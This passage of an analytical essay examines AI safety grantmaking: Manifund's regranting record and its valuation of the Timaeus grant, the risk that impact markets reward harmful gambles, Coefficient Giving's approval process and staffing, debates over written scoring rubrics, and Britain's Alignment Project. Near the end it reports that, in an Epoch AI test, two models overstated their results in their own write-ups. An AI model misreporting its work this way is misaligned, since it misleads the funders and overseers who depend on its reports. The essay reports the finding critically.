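| Center for AI Safety, a site for essays | $250,000 from one person | Poorer fit: the regrantor led the organisation |
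| SaferAI, which studies AI risk management | $100,000 from one person | Poorer fit: perhaps growing too fast |

Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, a field called developmental interpretability. It uses a mathematical theory to look for phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in the network as it learns. Richardson did not feel well placed to judge whether this would help with alignment, but liked that the idea was new, that the team had a detailed six-month plan, and that the work could matter a lot if the theory was right.

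In a draft, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson also mentioned that two respected researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had endorsed the agenda, and thought it made sense to give weight to their judgement. The published version lacks that sentence. Wentworth's endorsement deserves some weight because he thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problems, so he presumably doesn't praise new agendas just to be polite. But anyone relying on these endorsements still has to decide whether Wentworth and Kosoy are good judges of which research is promising.

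The four regrantors were not independent judges either. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, the team's leader, at MATS. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, then added money because Hubinger had funded and endorsed the project. Richardson considered Hubinger's acquaintance with Hoogland exactly the kind of private information that regranting should use, and that seems right. But the number of regrantors behind a project is weak evidence of its quality if most of them are following the first.

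Timaeus and its collaborators later published many papers, held a conference and gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Richardson concluded that the agenda had proved worth pursuing. These results show that other researchers took an interest, but not that anyone can use phase transitions to make an AI system safer.

Richardson discussed whether a grant might do harm only in the case of Epoch. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made that grant because he thought better tests would help people forecast AI progress and inform policymakers. Richardson worried that companies could use such tests as training signals, and noted that OpenAI had commissioned an earlier one, FrontierMath. The proposal was confidential, so readers could not check who would own the new test.

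The objections to the other two were milder. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had used his budget for its new essay site, where he became editor-in-chief. Richardson thought a donor who admired the center's work could give to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the grant's inclusion, pointing out that the site was only weeks old. Adam Gleave still supported his grant to SaferAI, partly because SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

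Austin Chen, a founder of Manifund, added that none of the three grants was necessarily bad. Each was a large grant from one very busy person to an organisation that already had money, so another funder could have made it just as well. He had also seen the opposite problem, a "game of chicken" in which everyone thought a project was obviously good and waited for someone else to pay for it.

### What a funder can learn from its own successes

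Manifund published the review while raising money for its next round and chose which grants to discuss, so its admissions are more credible than its praise. A reader can trust that Manifund's money was the first Timaeus received for research, since Hoogland confirms it, and that Manifund has doubts about the Epoch grant. A reader can't judge the average grant from six that Manifund selected. But Manifund publishes every regrant, so an outsider could check a random sample of 30 of the 331.

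In 2026 Manifund went much further in its claims for Timaeus, which had by then merged into a new organisation, Resolution. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donors as if they had bought shares. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

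$$\frac{0.20 \times 160{,}000{,}000}{599{,}700} \approx 53$$

By this calculation, the $143,000 in regrants is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regranting since it began. If Timaeus deserves 10% of the credit instead of 20%, the regrants are worth $3.8 million, less than that budget. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which reduces an early investor's share whenever a start-up sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three following years, the early donors would have kept $0.8^3$, or about half, of their original stake, worth $3.9 million.

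A more basic problem is that the return measures how much money Timaeus's successor raised. Coefficient Giving presumably thinks highly of Resolution, but this is another grantmaker's prediction, made before Resolution has had time to do much. An organisation that raised a lot of money and did great harm would score just as well. By this measure, the early donors to OpenAI made some of the best AI safety grants in history, a claim their critics reject.

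Richardson had also thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. In that case, the regrants brought its work forward by several months and gave the team more security. That may have been valuable, but it doesn't entitle the donors to a share of the credit for all of Timaeus's later work.

### Paying for what worked

Manifund's founders originally wanted a real market of this kind. Retroactive funding pays researchers only after their results are in, so someone has to cover their costs until then. Investors can do this by buying impact certificates, which are tradable claims on the later reward.

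In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a scientist who needs $1 million for a project that would end malaria in Senegal, a benefit worth $5 million. Foundations don't think it will work, but investors do, and they buy the project's certificate for $1 million. If the project works, a foundation pays them $5 million for the certificate. The foundation doesn't have to predict whether the project will work, and investors who predict badly lose their own money.

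A foundation could save money this way even when most projects fail. Suppose each malaria project costs $1 million and a quarter of the foundation's picks succeed. The foundation would spend an average of $4 million per success. An investor whose picks succeed half the time would spend $2 million. Both gain if the foundation buys the successful project's certificate for $3 million.

Manifund's first trial, in 2023, distributed $30,000 in prizes to 20 forecasting projects. The trial closest to AI safety that year used an Open Philanthropy contest for essays on AI, which had $225,000 in prizes. Manifund invited the entrants to sell certificates in their essays. Five essays had certificates, but none of them won, so the investors got nothing from the prizes. Manifund rated this trial 2 out of 10. It had approached the entrants without an official partnership, and the investment came after the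 entrants had written their essays. Retroactive payments for safety work have otherwise been rare and small on Manifund. One, a regrant of about $1,000 in November 2025, was for presenting a poster at a workshop.

In *What happened to impact markets*, Chen reports that the plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out". A market needs projects, investors and a final buyer at the same time, and arranging this isn't worth the effort for small sums. People who can pick good projects are scarce, and most donors would rather pay for future work than for work already done. When Chen offered a session on impact markets at a conference in 2026, nobody signed up. He still considers them the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and Manifund plans demonstrations with pretend money.

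He now thinks founders could get many of the benefits by starting ordinary companies, which can sell shares to early backers and collect prizes from large funders. One safety fund has invested $400,000 in one such company and $350,000 in another.

### A certificate can't be worth less than nothing

The main objection to these markets is that they reward harmful gambles. If a project has equal chances of doing 10 units of good and 30 units of harm, its expected value is

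$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-30) = -10$$

and nobody should fund it. But if it does harm, its certificate is merely worthless, and the investors don't have to pay for the damage. If a later buyer pays 10 for a success, the certificate's expected value is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = +5$$

Investors will therefore fund the project if it costs less than 5. They will even prefer it to a project that costs the same and is certain to do 4 units of good.

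Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt made this argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). They considered the problem especially serious for work on catastrophic risks, where a project might speed up AI or intensify the race between companies. With ordinary grants, a harmful project needs at least one funder who mistakenly thinks it does good, but in an impact market, everyone can know that the project is harmful in expectation and still profit from funding it. Chen's companies have the same flaw, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

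One remedy is for buyers never to pay more than a project's expected value at the start. Denis Drescher, who helped set up an early impact market, built a definition of "attributed impact" around this rule. If every buyer in the example followed it, nobody would pay for the project, because its expected value was −10. But a buyer who has just seen a success may decide that the project was never very dangerous. If the buyer puts the original chance of harm at 20%, the expected value appears to have been 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2, and investors have a reason to fund the project again. A single rich buyer who ignores the rule also brings back the whole problem. In a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, Drescher listed attributed impact as one of five safeguards and was not confident that all five together would be enough.

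The rule also means the buyer must again judge what might have happened, which is some of the work the market was supposed to save. Alexander concedes this, though he thinks spotting possible disasters is somewhat easier than predicting success. Refusing to list dangerous projects also requires somebody to recognise the danger first. Drescher's team promised to remove harmful certificates and to shut its site down if necessary, but less careful operators could list whatever the team removed on another site.

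Other people proposed making investors pay for harm by putting down a deposit, which they would lose if the project turned out badly. In the example, a deposit of 10 would cancel the expected profit, and a deposit of 30 would make the investors' expected result match the true −10. This works in principle, but a project with only a 10% chance of doing the same harm is worth +6 and would need the same deposit of 30, so many good projects would never find backers. Investors could buy insurance instead, with trusted judges deciding what the insurer owes. But neither investors nor insurers could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, which is the harm AI safety funders most want to avoid.

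Letting people bet against a certificate doesn't help. The certificate in the example is worth 5 to an investor however harmful the project is, so someone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average.

Drescher's team replied that ordinary prizes create the same incentive and don't routinely cause disasters. That is fair for small prizes, because nobody is likely to start a dangerous project for a share of $30,000. For the same reason, the trials so far are no evidence that a market with billions of dollars would be safe.

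### Waiting for a verdict

Payment after results assumes that a buyer can eventually tell whether a project did good, which is reasonable for some projects. In 2023 Chen gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which became a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. A funder who wanted such tools could have promised a reward once two companies were using them, and few people would dispute whether that condition had been met. Manifund now encourages purchase agreements, which work this way.

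People still disagree about the value of reinforcement learning from human feedback, although companies have used it in products with hundreds of millions of users. If researchers had sold certificates in that work in 2017, a buyer who agreed with Christiano might have paid a great deal for them in 2023, and one who agreed with Habryka would have paid nothing. An investor would only have needed to guess that at least one rich buyer would share Christiano's view, not to know who was right.

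Investors in such a market would learn to predict funders' opinions, as speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund already have reason to do. If investors became good at this, prices would closely match the later rewards, and the market would look accurate even if the funders were wrong about what makes AI safe.

Waiting longer might help, but the wait would be too long for investors. Chen half-jokes that the final buyer will probably be God or a future superintelligence that shares human values. Such a superintelligence might well be able to work out which research of the 2020s had mattered. But it would exist only if things had gone well, so it could never judge investors who had funded a disaster.

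## Coefficient Giving, public funders and the call for written criteria

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, about ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence. Two people usually decide on each grant, the grantmaker who investigates it and one colleague who approves it. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away much less, and uses published criteria, expert reviewers and a board. Some critics want private funders to go further and score every application on a written scale.

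### From first conversation to payment

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, puts its 2025 giving to all causes at over $1 billion, so AI safety received roughly a third. (Transformer's figure of $205 million since January 2024 was much lower, perhaps because approved grants take time to appear in the public database.)

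Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual procedure. Staff find most grantees themselves. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and may send senior colleagues a short note to gauge their interest. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. It covers why the work would matter, what might go wrong, and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator then writes a fuller case for the approvers. More than 99.5% of the grants they approve go ahead. Certain senior staff can also make "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval.

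In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and reduced the approvals a typical grant needs to one besides the investigator's. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wanted to start an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after first talking to him.

A second opinion protects against mistakes only if it is independent. Suppose a project is slightly harmful, and each judge has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it does good. If two people judge it independently, both will be wrong less than 3% of the time. But most of what the approver knows about a grant comes from the investigator's write-up. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says that a grant can look obviously good to someone who has spent months on the subject but not to a busy approver, so part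 of the job is to argue for it internally. If the approver usually accepts the argument, the chance that both are wrong will be closer to 16% than to 3%.

The funder has deliberately accepted some of this risk. Under an older rule, Open Philanthropy's programme officers could make up to 40% of their grants without persuading Karnofsky and Tuna, provided the two could imagine supporting those grants if they knew more. Up to another 10% did not have to meet that standard. This suits hits-based giving, since a leader without the specialist's knowledge might otherwise veto the best grant in the portfolio.

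### Calls for proposals and projects that staff invent

Some applicants come through public calls. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), for technical safety research, offered roughly $40 million over five months. Applicants began by sending 300 words. The call listed 21 research areas, with stars on eight favourites and a warning mark on three where proposals would face a high bar. The staff said the list was biased towards areas their evaluators knew.

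Two of the three areas with a warning mark were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. These are close to the hard problems that Wentworth thinks the field neglects. Wentworth's Alice, who understands a hard problem but has no results, would have found it easier to get funding by switching to a starred topic. However, the high bar may simply reflect how many weak proposals these areas attract, and the call did ask for methods that could still work on systems far more capable than people.

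Coefficient Giving's separate *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance lists six main considerations: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Staff assessed applications "holistically", with no published weights. At the first stage they concentrated on the first three, so they looked closely at possible harm mainly in applications that had already impressed them. Most people rejected at that stage got no feedback.

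The governance call closed in January 2026 because Coefficient Giving wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps. Its hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), explains how staff identify something that ought to exist, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, recruit a founder and help the new organisation start quickly. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes a public call for such founders, with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals.

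Developing projects with founders may produce better projects than waiting for applications, but it makes the investigator a poorer judge of them. Someone who thought of the project, chose the founder and helped write the plan will find it hard to recommend against funding it. Coefficient Giving requires investigators to list relationships and financial interests that might bias them, and acknowledges that they are often closely tied to grantees and other funders. A second investigator who had no part in designing the project could check for a different kind of bias, attachment to one's own idea, but this would take staff time, which the funder says it lacks.

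### Thirty to sixty people

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He had spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. He expected these people to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, which comes to $17–33 million each, or roughly $8,000–17,000 per working hour. Hazell had spent about a third of his own time on other tasks, such as hiring and advising grantees.

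Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding has grown faster than its staff. By Hazell's count, its programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in the three years to the end of 2025. Its yearly AI safety commitments are on course to grow sixfold in two years. It has kept up partly by making bigger grants. Most of its catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026.

Hazell regularly saw proposals that might well have deserved money get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He argued that the field's grantmakers had a strong record of starting organisations that would not otherwise exist, and cited the early grant to MATS. But he admitted that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, and joked that readers would have to trust him. The secrecy may be justified, since a policy group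 could lose influence if a funder took credit for its work. But it means that outsiders see only a few successes that the funder chose to publicise, and cannot count the failures.

According to the hiring post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and if Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

A commenter who has sometimes been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The fund's temporary judges allocate millions of dollars after a month or two, mostly to organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving could make quick judgements like these too if they work, and if they don't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm and should stop.

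Coefficient Giving replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want other funders so that they don't depend on just one. Some could do good with more money, but less good than Coefficient Giving could do by spending it elsewhere. Others are waiting for someone to investigate them again. The new staff would also spend much of their time inventing projects, which takes far longer than answering applications. So Coefficient Giving could spend its money faster with the staff it has, but chooses not to because it thinks slower work does more good. Whether that is right depends on how good the invented projects turn out to be, and most are too new to judge.

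The reply's author also mentioned having private information that made them less keen on some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees. Another commenter suggested sharing it with the fund, which would take far fewer resources than training a new grantmaker.

Hiring is slow because a bad grantmaker can do more damage than a bad researcher, whose work others can check before it has any effect. Coefficient Giving often ends a hiring round with fewer people than it planned. Hazell thought experienced people who could manage others were the scarcest. The hiring post's author partly disagreed and pointed to four recent graduates who had done well. A commenter noted that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) mentions a course that the training organisation BlueDot is preparing for new AI safety grantmakers.

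### The demand for a rubric

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a long criticism of the field's five main institutional funders. He had spent five years running funding rounds for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Panels of judges scored every application against a written rubric. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The organisers averaged the judges' scores and published them.

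He found nothing like this in AI safety. From public profiles, he concluded that almost nobody judging AI safety grants at the five funders had worked as a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement. He also published Open Philanthropy's letter declining to fund his group. In it, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". The letter contained no scores or benchmarks and left out several of the considerations the funder had published. He argued that without written scores, grantmakers can favour whatever appeals to them and never notice.

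The critic had a large stake, because several of the funders had turned his group down and it had stopped operating for lack of money. He also wanted different priorities as well as a better procedure, since he believed that the field paid for about three researchers for every advocate and should reverse the ratio. His stake and his priorities don't make his description of the procedure wrong. He sent the five funders a draft, and several corrected factual errors, but in his view none of the corrections affected the main point. He may still have overstated that point, since Open Philanthropy had a formal template for its internal write-ups. Applicants don't see those write-ups, so they can't tell how consistent they are.

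Grantmakers gave him several reasons for working informally. One feared that applicants would do whatever scored points, such as arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another manager had once liked the idea of scoring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right, and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses.

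The critic answered that a funder can add a score for the quality of meetings, just as food inspectors check more than one thing in a kitchen. But deciding whether a meeting was good, unlike seeing whether a kitchen floor is clean, takes political judgement, and the rubric was supposed to make that judgement less arbitrary.

### Scoring a project that may do harm

Rubrics worked for homelessness services because people could count the apartments and agreed that more housing was good. Medical reviewers at the National Institutes of Health also score proposals against written criteria, but they often disagree about which ones are best.

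In AI safety, a rubric can also hide the most important disagreement. Suppose two reviewers score a project to make AI models follow instructions more reliably. Both think the team is excellent, but one thinks the work will reduce the risk from AI and the other thinks it will mostly help companies build stronger models.

| Criterion, scored 0 to 10 | Reviewer who expects benefit | Reviewer who expects harm |
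|---|---|---|
| Quality of the team | 9 | 9 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 8 |
| Budget | 8 | 8 |
| Effect on risk | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 8.25 | 6.25 |

If the threshold is 6, the project passes on either reviewer's scores. Yet the second reviewer thinks the excellent team makes the project worse, because a weak team would probably fail to speed anything up. Competence should multiply a project's effect, whether good or bad. If $p$ is the chance that the team succeeds and $v$ the effect of success, which may be negative, then the score should be

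$$S = p\,v$$

If $p = 0.8$ and one reviewer sets $v$ at 8 while the other sets it at $-8$, their scores are +6.4 and −6.4. The funder can now see that it has to decide which reviewer is right about the effect, and that more information about the team won't help.

Whoever chooses the criteria can also settle a dispute without arguing for their side. The critic suggested counting meetings, papers, videos or laws per dollar. A follower of Wentworth would reward understanding of the hard part of the problem, and a funder using the survey by O'Brien and colleagues would reward work that shows results within two years. All three could apply their criteria consistently and fund entirely different people.

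Grantmakers have better reason to record scores than to obey them. Without a record of everyone's marks, MATS could not have discovered that its coding test didn't predict mentors' ratings. If Coefficient Giving scored each grant on its theory of change, team and risk of harm, it could check five years later whether any of those scores had predicted outcomes it could observe. The critic would let grantmakers overrule a total score as long as they wrote down why. He estimated that designing and explaining such rubrics for AI governance grants would cost about $600,000 a year, which is small compared with $1 billion in grants.

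### Britain's Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute, a public funder, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners have raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of the applications and 59% of the shortlist. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

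Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, where applicants had 500 words to explain the problem, 500 for the timetable and 200 for the budget. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria for that stage: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. The published schedule allowed one week between the deadline and the results. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with help from an expert, called a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the final versions.

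The final panel was independent of the sponsors. Coefficient Giving's investigators also help applicants improve their plans, but then recommend the grant themselves. The British arrangement takes more time but better protects against people becoming too attached to projects they helped shape.

In an earlier AI Security Institute programme on protecting society's systems and infrastructure from AI risks, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and a panel chose 20 of those. With that many reviewers, each is less likely to be a friend of the applicants. But many may be unfamiliar with ideas that a proposal takes for granted, as the 2025 survey of AI experts suggests.

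The Alignment Project publishes its five criteria, but its guidance gives no weights, and each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria. None of the five published criteria directly covers whether a successful project might speed up dangerous AI. The feasibility criterion includes "potential risks and mitigation strategies", which an applicant could easily take to mean the risk of missing a deadline.

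In one of the winning projects, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They want to make the result of training easier to predict, and so easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. The project is plainly relevant, innovative and actionable, and the team is strong. But someone worried about capabilities externalities would also want to know what happens if the faster training works and the steering doesn't, and they couldn't learn that from high marks on the five criteria.

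The Alignment Project is also stricter than Coefficient Giving after making an award. It normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones, and requires a final report. Coefficient Giving doesn't ask most grantees for formal written reports, though its investigators often check in every six months. Milestones make it harder for researchers to take the money and do nothing, but also harder to abandon a plan that no longer makes sense, which good researchers sometimes should do.

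A smaller programme, the AI Safety Fund (AISF), comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. In a call for cybersecurity research, AISF (2024) gave applicants written evaluation criteria and promised that critical views of its funders would not rule out a proposal. The promise addresses the worry that AI companies will not fund their critics. Outsiders could test it by counting the grantees who later published findings that embarrassed those companies.

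### Money from the companies' own founders

That worry will soon apply to much larger sums. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, the total would be about $37 billion a year. Most of it may go to causes other than AI safety, but 5% would still be $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

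So much money would make the unilateralist's curse more dangerous, as it was in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round. If Coefficient Giving rejected a project because it seemed harmful, the applicant would have more funders to try next.

Coefficient Giving is preparing for new donors by encouraging its strongest grantees to grow now, because it thinks organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. This should give later donors more places to give. But decisions made quickly in 2026 will also shape which organisations look established when those donors arrive, and donors without advisers will probably rely on how established an organisation looks.

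The founders also have a financial stake in the dispute over whether to halt the development of more powerful AI, because a halt could make Anthropic's shares worth much less. A commenter on Hazell's post claimed that Anthropic shareholdings had corrupted AI safety funding and were the reason campaigns for a pause got so little. The commenter offered no evidence, and a funder could also refuse such a campaign because it expected the campaign to backfire. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Donors could make Berger's claim easier to believe by letting judges who think Anthropic does harm distribute some of the money, much as Tallinn reserves money for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks.

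### Whether AI can do the judging

If grantmakers are scarce, AI models might do some of their work. MATS already uses language models to score applications. Models can also write proposals and papers, so a funder has to ask how well models can tell good research from bad, including research they wrote themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Working code and a finished experiment were poor signs that the research was good. A grantmaker who saw only the output might have been satisfied, and few grantmakers know a question as well as the people who first worked on it.

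In October 2026 Epoch AI reported on a similar test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch could tell because it had the human method for comparison, but a funder reading a report on a new way to detect deception usually has no such benchmark. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

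AI agents have done much better where success is easy to measure, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Models are also improving quickly, so the scores in Epoch's test may soon be out of date. Better models will still have trouble judging research whose value depends on how future AI systems behave, for the same reason people do.

AI-written research could also make a grantmaker's job harder, because it takes little effort to produce. Suppose an AI reviewer approves 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones. If half of 100 reports are sound, it approves 45 sound and 15 unsound reports, so three-quarters of those it approves are sound. If AI-written submissions reduce the sound share to a tenth, it approves 9 sound and 27 unsound reports, so only a quarter are sound, even though the reviewer is no worse than before. For now, a grantmaker could more safely use AI to check whether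 a grantee's code runs and its figures match its data, and use the hours saved to judge whether the result matters.
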